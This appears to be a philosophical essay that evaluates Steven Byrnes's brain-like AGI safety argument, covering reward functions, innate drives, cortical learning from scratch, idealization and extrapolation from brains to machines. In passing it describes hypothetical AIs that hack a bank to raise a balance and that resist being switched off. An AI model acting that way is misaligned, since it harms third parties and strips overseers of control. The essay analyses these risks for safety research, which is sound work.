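Premise 1a is the surprising one. Most people would agree that hunger comes from an innate drive, but they might say that a hunger striker's desire for freedom comes from reason. Byrnes asks why she cares about freedom and not about ironing the creases out of banknotes. Any answer will be something else she cares about, and he can ask the same question about that. He thinks the questions can end only with something that feels good or bad in itself, and that such feelings come from innate drives. He adds that an algorithm doesn't develop a sense of justice on its own. If programmers set every reward in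 MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero, it would keep making random moves forever.

The conclusion is that motives depend on both the reward function and what the system experiences, so the reward function alone does not settle them. Byrnes stresses that programmers will control only part of that experience, because a brain-like AGI would keep learning after they released it into the world.

### Conclusion 2: that code cannot refer directly to concepts the system has yet to learn

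- 2a. A brain-like AGI would learn its concepts from scratch and store them as patterns without labels.
- 2b. The aims that people would want it to have, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or acting ethically, involve concepts of this kind.
- 2c. When programmers write the reward function, they can't know which patterns will later represent those concepts.

Programmers can't write a reward function that refers directly to learned concepts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines a typical piece of learned knowledge as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A programmer who wanted to reward kindness would have to know which of countless such patterns represented it.

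Evolution found indirect solutions to the same difficulty. In *Symbol grounding and human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how one might work in newly hatched geese, which learn to follow their mother. He considers the sketch plausible but not established. He suggests that a crude innate detector responds to anything roughly mother-like. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, this detector trains a Thought Assessor to recognize whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops for good, and the steering subsystem rewards the gosling for staying near whatever the assessor recognizes. The genome can thus direct the gosling to its own mother without containing a description of her. The method can go wrong, since goslings without a mother will follow a boot or a box.

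Unlike evolution, programmers could wait until the AGI had learned a concept, find it by examining the system's internal workings, and attach a reward to it. Byrnes favours research on such methods but warns against relying on them. There might be millions of patterns to examine, some as hard to describe as a good salesperson's instincts, and they would keep changing as the system learned. A company that kept stopping its AGI to inspect it might also lose out to a less careful competitor.

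### Conclusion 3: by default its motives will not be human ones

- 3a. The motives of a brain-like AGI will depend on its reward function (conclusion 1).
- 3b. Human social drives, such as those behind compassion and guilt, are not necessary for general intelligence.
- 3c. Unless they make a special effort, developers will include only the drives that intelligence requires and whatever others suit their own aims.

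Therefore a brain-like AGI will by default lack human social drives and have motives unlike those of any human.

Byrnes thinks intelligence requires some drives. One is probably curiosity, at least early in training, before a system has learned that new information is useful. Another may be a tendency to pay attention to people and their speech. Without it, a curious system might spend all its time finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

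To support premise 3b, he points to people who have general intelligence even though their social drives differ greatly from the usual ones. He has known two or so high-functioning sociopaths well. They understood science, language and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also say what was ethical but had no desire to act on it. He grants that such people have some social drives, since they would rather manipulate people than toys. He also mentions autistic people and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and feels hardly any negative social emotions.

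For premise 3c, he imagines asking a machine-learning researcher to build an AI that increases a bank balance. The researcher would almost certainly write a reward function that refers to the balance, and no human has an innate drive like that. The AI would work well at first, but once it was capable enough, it might borrow the money or hack into the bank. The developers couldn't just add compassion instead, because nobody yet knows how to write it as code.

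Byrnes expects the motives of brain-like AGI to be both nonhuman and dangerous, but he argues for the two claims separately. His argument for the danger is that a capable system with almost any long-term goal has reason to resist being switched off.

### Conclusion 4: the circuits behind human social instincts could help

- 4a. Human concern for others comes from innate circuits in the steering subsystem, combined with experience.
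- 4b. These circuits manage to respond to learned concepts, despite the difficulty in conclusion 2.
- 4c. A brain-like AGI would learn in a similar way, so similar circuits could have similar effects in it.

Working out these circuits could therefore help researchers build AI that cares about people. Byrnes develops the idea in *Two paths forward*. One path is to choose a specific goal for an AGI and find a way to instill it. The other is to give the AGI the drives that produce human kindness, perhaps after weakening those behind spite and the desire for power. He recommends pursuing both, and is somewhat more hopeful about the second because humans show that such drives can produce altruism.

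Byrnes has a partial idea of how the circuits work. He proposes that when we see someone take a punch in the stomach, our cortical activity overlaps with the activity for being punched ourselves. The assessor that predicts wincing therefore responds weakly, and the steering subsystem receives a brief signal of what the other person feels. An innate circuit could turn that signal into sympathy, but a different circuit could turn it into envy or spite. Byrnes ranks decoding these circuits first among the ways neuroscientists could help with AGI safety. Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts.

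Raising an AGI in a loving family would not replace this work. Byrnes notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and that some of those people have lost limbs as a result. Experience affects a mind only through the drives it already has. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he examines how programmers might transfer human drives into an AGI's code, and what would lead it to take pride in some traits and not others.

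Byrnes also warns that researchers couldn't assume the resulting AGI would behave like a person. They might decode only the 20% of the circuitry that accounts for most human social behaviour, and the AGI would probably grow up without a human body or a human community. It might also have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones. Because of these differences, its designers couldn't argue that it was safe on the grounds that most people are. They would need a theory of how innate drives and experience together produce moral feelings, which he compares to a textbook that nobody has written yet.

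## Which kind of idealization the brain model is

Byrnes's four conclusions rest on a model of the brain that is inexact in several places. In the model's simplest form, the cortex is useless until it learns, the steering subsystem never changes, the boundary between the two subsystems is clean, and the whole cortex runs one algorithm. Byrnes qualifies each of these claims. How much the inexactness matters depends partly on whether the claims are deliberate falsehoods or beliefs that may be slightly wrong, because the two need different defences.

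### Order in the cortex before experience

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to edges at one angle. Cats and ferrets already have this orientation selectivity when their eyes open, about a week after birth for kittens and a month for ferrets. According to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, ferrets have it even if experimenters keep them in darkness from before the age when light through their closed eyelids can affect the cortex. Ferrets therefore don't need to see blurred shapes through their eyelids to develop it. Direction selectivity, a preference for edges moving in one direction, does depend on experience and appears only after the animal has begun to see.

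In cats, ferrets and monkeys, the selective cells also form an orderly map, in which the preferred angle changes smoothly across the surface of the cortex. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that activity in a ferret's visual cortex before its eyes open partly predicts its adult map. Animals reared in the dark still have rudimentary maps, though the cells are less selective. According to *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain*, kittens that see nothing for their first three weeks develop normal maps, but these deteriorate if the deprivation continues.

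A reader named Jan raised this evidence in the comments under *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Edges have existed as long as eyes have, so Jan asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start in recognizing them. Byrnes asked whether the cells would still be selective without retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes open. He suspects the waves act as fake sensory data for the cortex to learn from. Jan replied that blocking the waves damages the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes, and that mice with poorly coordinated waves can't follow moving stripes.

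This reply seems to help Byrnes at least as much as Jan. If the cortex needs patterned input to develop properly, it may be learning before the animal sees anything. Zhao and colleagues also describe experiments that rerouted nerve fibres from the eye into the auditory pathway, after which the auditory cortex developed groups of orientation-selective cells like those in the visual cortex. So the genes don't have to specify such a map in the visual cortex. The early patterns in ferrets do survive when experimenters temporarily silence the signals from the retina, but they may still have needed those signals to form.

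Retinal waves can't explain a recent result from brain organoids, because these small clumps of neural tissue, grown from stem cells, have no connection to any sense organ. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states*, van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues recorded from eight human organoids. The cells fired in bursts lasting a few hundred milliseconds. On average, 28 per cent of the cells fired at least twice in every burst, and these cells kept much the same order from one burst to the next. The version published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025 also reports similar sequences in slices of cortex from newborn mice, but not in cultures of cortical cells that had lost their original arrangement. The researchers conclude that the sequences come from an architecture that forms during development and not from experience.

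The headline of the university's announcement, UC Santa Cruz's *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), adds that the instructions are "for understanding the world", which the experiment doesn't show. A repeatable order of firing need not represent anything, and an organoid has no body whose behaviour the sequences could improve. Some earlier work that the researchers cite poses more difficulty for Byrnes, who uses the hippocampus as his standard example of a memory that starts out empty. In the third week after birth, a rodent's hippocampus produces sequences resembling those it will later produce as the animal moves along a track, apparently without any relevant experience.

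Early order in the cortex may not be much use to the animal. In *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*, Sigrid Trägenap and colleagues studied ferrets at the moment their eyes opened. What the ferrets saw produced strong activity in the visual cortex, but the activity varied so much from one showing to the next that it was a poor guide to what they were looking at. The activity became reliable with experience. According to a notice about the study from FIAS (2025), a research institute in Frankfurt, nobody yet knows whether the same is true of other senses.

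This evidence counts strongly against the idea that the cortex's connections start out random in every respect. Byrnes comes close to claiming this in *Two subsystems*, where he writes that the learning subsystem's adjustable values "start out random". But his definition of learning from scratch requires only that the outputs don't help the animal until learning begins. That definition is consistent with these studies, partly because it is so hard to test. None of them shows a cortex helping an animal before it has had any activity to learn from.

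Another problem with relying on evidence from newborns is that some of the cortex's later abilities could mature on a genetic timetable, as teeth do, even if the cortex contributes nothing to a newborn's behaviour. Jan made a related point with an extreme example, a learning rule whose first step sets every connection to its adult value. A cortex with this rule would start out useless and then "learn", but all its knowledge would come from the genes.

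### A changing steering subsystem and a moving boundary

The steering subsystem can change during an animal's life, though short descriptions of the model often make it sound fixed. Marblestone, in his Asterisk essay, calls it "relatively static" but says it has some capacity to rewire itself. Besides the mouse circuit that responds to won fights, Byrnes mentions a circuit in the rat hypothalamus that permanently raises the animal's appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, keeps its maps of sights, sounds and eye movements aligned and can realign them if an animal wears prism glasses. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, add that puberty, body fat and social dominance all change the relative strength of innate drives.

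Byrnes treats these cases as circuits with a few adjustable values, not as learning algorithms. He guesses that about eight values might be enough to align the maps in the superior colliculus, though he says he doesn't know the details. He accepts that there could in principle be a grey area, but says that every real example he has looked into is clearly one or the other. These examples are consistent with his claim that the steering subsystem does little or no learning from scratch, but they show that the simplified version, in which it never changes, is false.

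Byrnes has already moved the boundary between the subsystems. In the first version of the posts, he wrote that the whole telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain, learned from scratch. In July 2024 he took the pallidum, a group of structures beneath the cortex, out of the learning subsystem because he had come to see parts of it as an extension of the brainstem's arousal system. He also removed the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. He still thinks one of its main functions is to help run the cortex's learning algorithm, but it does other things too. The changes reduced the learning subsystem from 96 per cent of the brain's volume to "more than 90 per cent", so the remainder may have more than doubled from its original 4 per cent.

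The classification of some brain regions is still unsettled. Byrnes thinks parts of the pallidum could go in either subsystem, depending on where one takes a learning algorithm's inputs and outputs to begin. Chen and Macosko put the whole pallidum in the steering subsystem. The olfactory bulb, which handles smell, develops as part of the cortex but may work more like the thalamus. These cases suggest that the boundary between the subsystems is partly a matter of convention, at least for borderline regions.

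### One algorithm or many

The cortex is not literally uniform. It has between three and six layers in most places and more in the visual cortex of primates, and one study that Byrnes cites distinguishes 180 areas. Jan added that regions develop differently, and said that probably only the neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins believed in literal uniformity. Byrnes replied with a passage in which Hawkins says he doesn't believe in it either. All three seem to accept that the regions have a great deal in common.

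Byrnes's conclusions don't require even that much, since his definition of learning from scratch allows for any number of different algorithms. He also writes that his view of how soon scientists might reverse-engineer the cortex doesn't depend on uniformity. But one of his arguments for learning from scratch starts from uniformity, and it becomes weaker the more the regions differ. If uniformity turned out to be false, his conclusions would still follow from the learning hypothesis, but there would be less reason to believe the hypothesis.

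### A hypothesis that its author believes

Byrnes puts forward most of the disputed claims as true, so saying that all models are idealized would be a poor defence of his model against this evidence. He describes himself as "quite confident" that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch, and calls the section where he weighs the evidence "I think I'm right". He does say that he will treat the hypothesis as true for the rest of the series, but unlike a physicist who treats a pendulum as frictionless, he thinks his assumption is true.

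A few details do fit the Galilean pattern, such as "useless at birth", which Byrnes corrects in a footnote. The 2024 revision corrected an error instead, since he had believed the earlier claim and later decided it was too broad. He also doesn't expect other scientists to complete the model the way Newton's successors added detail to his model of the planets, because he hopes they will leave the learning algorithms alone for now.

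He leaves those algorithms out because, he says, their details matter little for safety. This is close to minimalism, since it amounts to saying that the details make no difference to his conclusions about motives. But leaving them out is an abstraction, not an idealization, so he needs to defend it only where a conclusion depends on the missing detail.

Byrnes offers the brain model as a replacement for its rivals, not as one of several partial models that scientists use side by side, like the weather service's three models of the atmosphere. He likes evolutionary psychology but thinks it currently rests on a mistaken framework. He also rejects the popular comparison of evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, according to which the cortex would start life with useful knowledge already in its connections.

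So the core of the model is a hypothesis. Byrnes writes that the picture is "at least broadly right" and that he expects minor exceptions, which makes it an approximation in Norton's sense, an inexact description of the brain itself. Evidence of prewired knowledge in the cortex would therefore count against the hypothesis, and a supporter could not dismiss that evidence by saying that the model was only a simplification. Musgrave suspected economists of making this kind of switch from hypothesis to simplification.

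Byrnes's exchange with Jan contains a milder switch. Jan asked when the brain counts as "initialized", since it grows, prunes and adds connections while it is already active. The starting point could be the first synapse, for example, or birth. Byrnes replied by asking a different question, which was whether a program that someone might someday write to do the same useful things as the cortex, for the same reasons, might learn from scratch. Jan agreed that it might, and doubted that what evolution had put into the cortex was strictly necessary. But Jan was still not convinced that the real cortex starts with no genetic information in its connections, and was unsure how similar the brain and the program would be.

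So they had agreed about a possible program, not about the brain. That may be enough for some of Byrnes's claims about AI, as Jan suspected from the start, but not when Byrnes uses the brain as evidence, for example when he infers from human behaviour how innate circuits connect to learned concepts.

### Kirchhoff's challenge

Michael Kirchhoff, a philosopher of cognitive science, would say that Byrnes's model is idealized whatever Byrnes believes. In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), Kirchhoff argues that all models of neural representation are idealized and have no counterpart in reality. He writes in *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff’s The Idealized Mind* that "the brain does not literally compute". On this view, Byrnes's algorithms, predictions and reward signals would be tools for thinking about the brain, not things inside it. Kirchhoff adds that idealizations neither represent nor misrepresent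 anything, so they are neither true nor false.

In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, the philosopher Zoe Drayson asks how anyone could use such a model to reason about its target if it doesn't represent the target at all. Kirchhoff answers in *Author’s Reply to Zoe Drayson* that most models mix idealized parts with parts that may represent the target. He also says that the infinite population in the Hardy–Weinberg model is a mathematical tool for removing chance, not a false claim about real populations. The model gives biologists a baseline, so when a real population departs from the predicted proportions, they can look for selection or another cause.

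He also suggests using an idealization as the "if" part of a conditional. Byrnes's second conclusion fits this form: if the cortex learns all its concepts from scratch, then the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent justice. The conditional is plausible whether or not any real cortex learns this way. But Byrnes also wants to conclude something about actual people, and for that the "if" part has to be true, or nearly true. So Drayson's question still applies to the inferences that matter most here.

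Kirchhoff's doubts about computation are less damaging, because we can state the second conclusion without mentioning computation, as a claim about which cells respond to what and how they came to do so. Whether the genes determine those responses is a question about development, and it has an answer even if "algorithm" is only a useful way of talking.

### How independent the supporters are

If the model is a hypothesis, it needs evidence, and agreement among researchers is stronger evidence if they reached their views independently. Hawkins has a similar view, dividing the brain into an "old" part that has drives and a "new" part that learns. Marblestone supports Byrnes's version, as do Chen and Macosko. If these researchers got the idea from one another, their agreement adds little, just as two ecological models that both leave out crowding don't provide separate reasons to expect more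 prey.

Byrnes says that Hawkins's writings helped push him towards his own view, so their views are not independent. Marblestone proposed specialized training signals in 2016, several years before Byrnes's model, so his support on that point is fairly independent. But he seems to have taken the division into two subsystems and the idea of Thought Assessors from Byrnes. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the concept of the subsystems and for helping as they wrote their paper. They also thank Marblestone, who had cited Chen's earlier data in support of Byrnes.

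The mouse data that Marblestone cited contradicted many researchers' expectation that the cortex would have the greatest variety of cell types. One of those researchers, Richard Masland, had estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. Chen and Macosko add that in the steering subsystem the number of types rises steeply with the number of neurons, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types.

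This is good evidence that genes specify a lot of specific machinery in the steering subsystem. It is weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, because innate knowledge could lie in how cells connect rather than in their types. For example, before a ferret has seen anything, two neighbouring cells of the same type in its visual cortex can differ in their orientation selectivity, each responding most strongly to lines at a different angle. A count of cell types would miss that kind of structure.

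*Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), which Byrnes mentions only briefly, may be the best case of independent agreement. In it, George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains, with a boundary close to his. Byrnes added the book to his post two years after first publishing it, when a reader on Twitter suggested it, so he probably didn't get the idea from them. They can't have got it from his later posts. All three may still have relied on much of the same older research.

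People who agree about the brain can still disagree about what follows for AI. Hawkins starts from nearly the same division of the brain as Byrnes, but concludes that AGI poses little danger of a catastrophic accident, because a cortex on its own, like a map, has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex on its own. His reply seems right, and it shows that his case about AI depends mostly on what people attach to the learning part, and little on the division itself.

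### Which conclusions depend on the simplifications

An inexact hypothesis can still support a conclusion if the inexactness doesn't affect that conclusion. We can test this by replacing each simplification with something more realistic and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

| If this claim is false | 1. Motives depend on the reward function | 2. Code can't refer directly to learned concepts | 3. Motives are nonhuman by default | 4. Human social circuits could help |
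|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cortex is useless before it learns | Holds | Holds if only simple features are prewired; fails for any prewired abstract concept | Holds | Weaker if social concepts are prewired in the cortex |
| The steering subsystem never changes | Holds | Holds | Holds | Researchers must also work out how the circuits change |
| The boundary is clean | Holds | Holds | Holds | Researchers may have to look in other places |
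| The cortex runs one algorithm | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The first conclusion is hard to overturn. If an animal's reward function changes after it wins several fights, the rule for that change is part of the innate design, and a programmer who wrote a similar reward function would have written the rule too. A drive that arose in the cortex without rewards would be a bigger problem, because it would refute Byrnes's premise that all motives come from the steering subsystem. Even then, motives would still depend partly on the reward function.

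Byrnes finds this premise even in Hawkins, who writes that the neocortex's model of the world has no goals or values of its own. Yet Hawkins also describes "we", meaning that same model, as hoping for a better future that the old brain might ruin. Byrnes is right that the two statements conflict, but we can't tell from that which one is false.

The second conclusion depends heavily on what is prewired. Suppose the genes fix which cells in the visual cortex respond to a vertical edge. They could then attach a reward to seeing vertical edges, but this wouldn't help locate the cells that will come to represent justice, because those cells acquire that role only after many more stages of learning. The same is probably true of faces. An innate face detector, which Byrnes thinks the human brainstem already has, could make a baby look at people but couldn't distinguish the honest ones from the dishonest.

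Prewired abstract concepts would be different. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby have long argued that people have an innate mechanism for detecting cheats in social exchanges. If they are right, and the mechanism is in the cortex, the genome could connect it directly to anger without anything like a Thought Assessor, and the second conclusion would be false of at least one moral concept in humans. This would be true even if the mechanism took ten years to mature, so evidence that the cortex is useless at birth can't settle the question.

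Byrnes has a better argument than the evidence from newborns. An overriding desire to have as many biological descendants as possible would have been a large evolutionary advantage, but most people don't have this desire, and some don't even have the concept. This suggests that the genome can't easily attach a motive to an abstract idea. The argument isn't decisive, since for most of human history a desire for sex and a fondness for children would have produced descendants well enough. But it seems to make widespread prewiring of abstract concepts less likely. And the genome can't have prewired a concept such as curing Alzheimer's disease, because our ancestors never had any use for it.

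The third conclusion depends mainly on whether a mind can become generally intelligent without the usual human social drives, and hardly on the anatomy. The people Byrnes cites as evidence do have some social drives, and the tendency to attend to people and their speech, which he thinks an AGI may need, is arguably a social drive too. He replies in effect that this tendency could be very simple, since a program that recognizes human speech would be enough to produce it. Such a tendency seems very different from compassion. Still, he admits that there may be other necessary drives he hasn't thought of, and if several of them turned out to be social, the motives of a brain-like AGI might be less alien than he expects.

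The model's omissions affect the fourth conclusion most. Researchers can use the model to decide where to look for the circuits behind human kindness and roughly what those circuits should do, which supports the modest claim that studying them could help. But the model doesn't explain how the circuits work. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the brain implements any of these drives, and he thinks the circuitry may turn out to be "a frightfully complicated mess". Strevens's standard allows a model to leave out details that make no difference, but the details missing here determine whether a signal of someone else's pain produces sympathy or spite.

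Chen and Macosko give a reason to expect this gap to be hard to fill. They argue that a researcher who understands one patch of cortex has learned a lot about the others, because the same units repeat, but that in the steering subsystem she would have to study thousands of specialized cell types more or less one at a time. If they are right, leaving out detail is much safer in describing the learning subsystem than the steering subsystem.

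They also cite cases in which electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus or midbrain caused shame, despair or extreme generosity. This is some evidence that these regions play a part in social emotion. But their list also includes déjà vu, which seems to involve memory, and the model places memory in the learning subsystem. Stimulating one region can apparently produce effects that depend on others, so the shame and generosity may not come from circuits at the electrode. To copy the drives behind human kindness, researchers would need to know which circuits produce them, what input those circuits receive from the cortex, and how puberty and experience change them.

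## Whether the conclusions carry over from the brain to AGI design

If neuroscientists answered these questions and found that Byrnes is right about the brain, they still wouldn't know how a machine that nobody has built would work. Byrnes reasons first from his model to the brain and then from the brain to brain-like AGI, and even a perfect defence of the model's simplifications supports only the first step.

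Some invented numbers show how much can depend on the second step. A reader might think the model has an 80 per cent chance of being right about the brain. If it is right, she puts the chance that the first AGI will work in the same way at 50 per cent. If it is wrong, she still puts the chance at 20 per cent, because engineers might arrive at such a design anyway. Her overall estimate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2$, or 44 per cent. If neuroscientists then proved the model right, her estimate would rise only to 50 per cent. Her remaining doubt is about what engineers will do, and more research on the brain would hardly reduce it.

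### Two ways to read the argument

Byrnes often presents his project as conditional. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which introduces his posts, he asks readers to suppose that we someday build an AGI that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. He also writes that the posts will be useful if future AGI algorithms have the properties he describes, and that he would be inclined to call such algorithms brain-like. On this reading, his conclusions don't depend on how real brains work. If a machine learns its concepts from scratch, and programmers write its reward function before it has learned any, their code can't refer directly to those concepts, whether or not any animal has ever learned that way.

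Elsewhere Byrnes writes that if his neuroscience posts are "a bunch of baloney", readers should throw out "the whole rest of this series too". This fits an evidential reading, on which the brain is the reason to expect an AGI to have the properties in question. People are the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so how their brains produce it is some evidence of how a machine might.

A large error about the brain would have very different consequences under the two readings. The table covers the case where the brain doesn't divide into a part that learns from scratch and a part that supplies the drives.

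| Conclusion | Cost on the conditional reading | Cost on the evidential reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Motives depend on the reward function | None | Human behaviour no longer shows how much a reward function can explain |
| 2. Code can't refer directly to learned concepts | None | There is less reason to expect a capable machine to learn its concepts from scratch |
| 3. Motives are nonhuman by default | None, if developers can leave social drives out | Engineers who copied the cortex might copy social drives along with it |
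| 4. Human social circuits could help | Someone would have to invent the circuits | The circuits might not exist in a form that anyone could copy |

Byrnes's remark about throwing out the series is therefore too strong for the first conclusion. He points out that anyone could divide almost any published machine-learning program into a learning part and a steering part. In AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, the code that checks for checkmate would belong to the steering part. He thinks this division is obvious to people who write such programs, and that neuroscientists should use it more. If so, the first conclusion rests at least as much on experience with computers as on the brain, and a mistake about the hypothalamus would do little to weaken it.

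The remark is much closer to the truth for the fourth conclusion. Byrnes gives five stars out of five to research on the circuits behind human social instincts, and three to research that would check whether his neuroscience is right. The research on social instincts is based on the assumption that his neuroscience would pass that check.

The conditional reading protects the conclusions from errors about the brain but makes them less informative. People who want to prevent an accident need to know how likely anyone is to build such a machine, and they can't learn that from a conditional. Byrnes replies that we should plan for any plausible route to AGI. That is a good reason to study brain-like AGI even if another kind is more likely, but how much effort it deserves still depends on how likely it is.

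### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they test a substance on rats to find out whether it causes cancer in people. They use rats because experimenting on people would be unethical. But to rely on the results, they need to know that rats and people respond to the substance in the same way, and if they already knew how people respond, they wouldn't need the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews Steel's 2008 book about inferences of this kind.

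One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. But Trott explains that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, since they then know of the fewest differences. The assumption also fails fairly often. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, compared rats, mice and hamsters tested under similar conditions. A chemical that caused cancer in one of these species also caused it in another only about 75 per cent of the time, and rats and mice are far more alike than a brain and a computer.

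Steel's proposed solution, which he calls comparative process tracing, is to compare the two systems only at the steps where a difference would matter most. If a cause leads to its effect through several steps, and any difference in the early steps would show up in a later one, researchers can compare just the later step instead of tracing the whole process in people.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on grain and nuts. It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and people who eat more of it get more cancer, though something else could explain this. Researchers needed to know which animal people resemble. In all three species, the body first converts aflatoxin in much the same way, and mice do this fastest. The species differ at the next stage, where mice are far better than rats or people at making the product harmless. In rats, the product then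 binds to DNA in the liver and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat is the better guide.

More of the product binds to DNA in human cells than in rats, so Steel suggests treating the effect in rats as a minimum for people. Trott notes that the comparison is between human cells in a dish and cells in living rats, and that a sceptic would also want results from rat cells in a dish.

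The method works because researchers can test human cells, but there is no AGI to test. On the conditional reading, Byrnes avoids the circle by defining brain-like AGI as a machine that shares the relevant properties with the brain. This doesn't show that the machines people build will fit the definition. On the evidential reading, he is in a worse position than the toxicologist because he can't compare even one step of the process in the brain with the same step in an AGI. The best he can do is compare brains with existing AI systems.

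How closely an AGI must resemble the brain depends on the conclusion being carried over. Wilde and Parkkinen (2017), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, report Steel's view that more specific conclusions require more closely matching mechanisms. Showing that a chemical is a cancer risk for people requires less similarity than showing how large the risk is. Similarly, the claim that an AGI's motives will depend on its reward function requires little more than that the AGI learns from rewards, but the claim that circuits modelled on ours would make it kind requires a much closer match.

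Some critics think no such inference from animals to people is reliable, because there are always differences that matter. Wilde and Parkkinen answer with the case of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in coal tar and tobacco smoke. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classed it as a human carcinogen without adequate studies of cancer in people exposed to it. The agency knew the chemical caused tumours in eight kinds of animal, including mice, monkeys, newts and ducks. Researchers had also found important steps of the mechanism in people, such as DNA damage of the right kind in chimney sweeps. If so many different animals get tumours, a peculiarity of one species is unlikely to be responsible.

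Byrnes can make a similar case for the two-part brain. He thinks the arrangement is older than the vertebrates, and that the fruit fly's learning centre, called the mushroom body, may share an origin with our cortex. If flies, birds and mammals all have a learning part and a steering part, the arrangement isn't peculiar to humans. But Wilde and Parkkinen point out that people plausibly share a mechanism with animals because they share ancestors. A machine has no ancestors, so it will share the brain's mechanism only if engineers copy the brain or independently arrive at the same design.

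### Copying the brain: a description used as a plan

Copying changes how a model relates to the thing it models. The philosopher Michael Poznic contrasts two examples in *Models in Engineering and Design*. Bioengineers build a "lung chip", a small device containing living cells, to represent a human lung. If the chip doesn't match the lung, they have to change the chip. An architect makes a model of a weekend cottage, but if the finished cottage doesn't match it, the builders have to change the cottage.

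As a description of the brain, Byrnes's model is like the lung chip, and he should revise it if it conflicts with the evidence. An engineer could also use it as a plan for a machine, the way builders use the architect's model. If the real cortex turned out to contain innate concepts, the plan would not be wrong, because the engineer could still build a machine without them. But human intelligence would no longer be evidence that a system of this kind can become generally intelligent, and a machine built to Byrnes's description might never learn much.

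Byrnes thinks such a plan would be far simpler than the brain. Plenty of people can program a network that learns to recognize dog breeds, though almost nobody can explain in full how the trained network does it. Likewise, engineers could copy the brain's learning rules without understanding what an adult brain has learned. They could also leave a lot out, since some people plan and live independently with no cerebellum or with only half a cortex, and an AGI wouldn't need the circuit that controls vomiting. These are good reasons to think engineers could copy the brain's main algorithms, but they don't show that anyone will choose to do it.

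In all but his fourth conclusion, Byrnes predicts which plan other people will settle on rather than recommending one, and his prediction could fail even if his description of the brain is perfect. In the fourth, he recommends that researchers consider giving an AGI drives like those behind human kindness. The designers have an advantage over the toxicologist, who can't make people more like rats. If their machine differs from a person in some way that matters, they can try to change it. But they would first need an accurate description of the human circuits. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the idea, warns in his Asterisk essay that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

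### Arriving at the same design independently

Engineers might also end up with something like a brain without trying to, if few other designs would work. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins make this kind of argument about artificial neural networks. They call it the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both do it are more likely to resemble each other.

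For example, infinitely many curves of the form $y = ax^2 + bx + c$ pass through any two points with different values of $x$. Adding a third point at another value of $x$ leaves only one. But the argument works only if we limit how complicated the curve can be, because infinitely many cubic curves pass through all three points.

Research on vision provides some evidence for the principle. Researchers train a network to recognize objects in photographs, then compare the activity of its units with brain recordings from subjects viewing the same photographs. In general, the better a network does its task, the better a weighted sum of its units' activity predicts the activity of real neurons. Early layers tend to match early visual areas, and later layers match later ones. Some units in the early layers respond to edges at particular angles, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do. Researchers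 have found similar matches for hearing and language.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a mathematical version of the principle. They distinguish two degrees of similarity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if some linear formula converts the activity of one into that of the other. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one corresponds to a single unit in the other, apart from a change of scale. Let $d$ be the number of units in a layer, and $m$ the smallest number that any network of that design must really use there to do the task well enough. If two networks do the task that well and are weakly aligned both at this layer and at the next, then

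$$\text{share of units that match one to one} \;\ge\; \frac{m}{d}.$$

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 of them, at least 80 units match between the two networks. A typical unit stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, which puts a kink in the network's response. A linear formula can't smooth out a kink, so the two networks must have their kinks in the same places.

A second theorem covers networks known to agree only at their final layer. If they are also minimal, which means roughly that they have no redundant units, their agreement extends to the layer before, and so on back through the network. There are exceptions, but a network with randomly chosen connection strengths would have no chance of being one. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that if brains and trained networks are both minimal, and learning doesn't favour the exceptions, similarity between them is "mathematically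 inevitable" for hard enough tasks.

Nobody has established either condition. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution might favour minimal brains because such brains use less energy. They also mention that untrained networks sometimes predict neural activity better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. So part of the resemblance comes from the network's design rather than the difficulty of the task.

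The theorems also assume that both networks do the same task. Evolution selected brains for surviving and reproducing, while developers train language models mostly to predict text and complete assignments. *Contravariance Theory* discusses a separate hypothesis, that networks trained on different tasks in the same world also converge, but expects much weaker similarity in that case.

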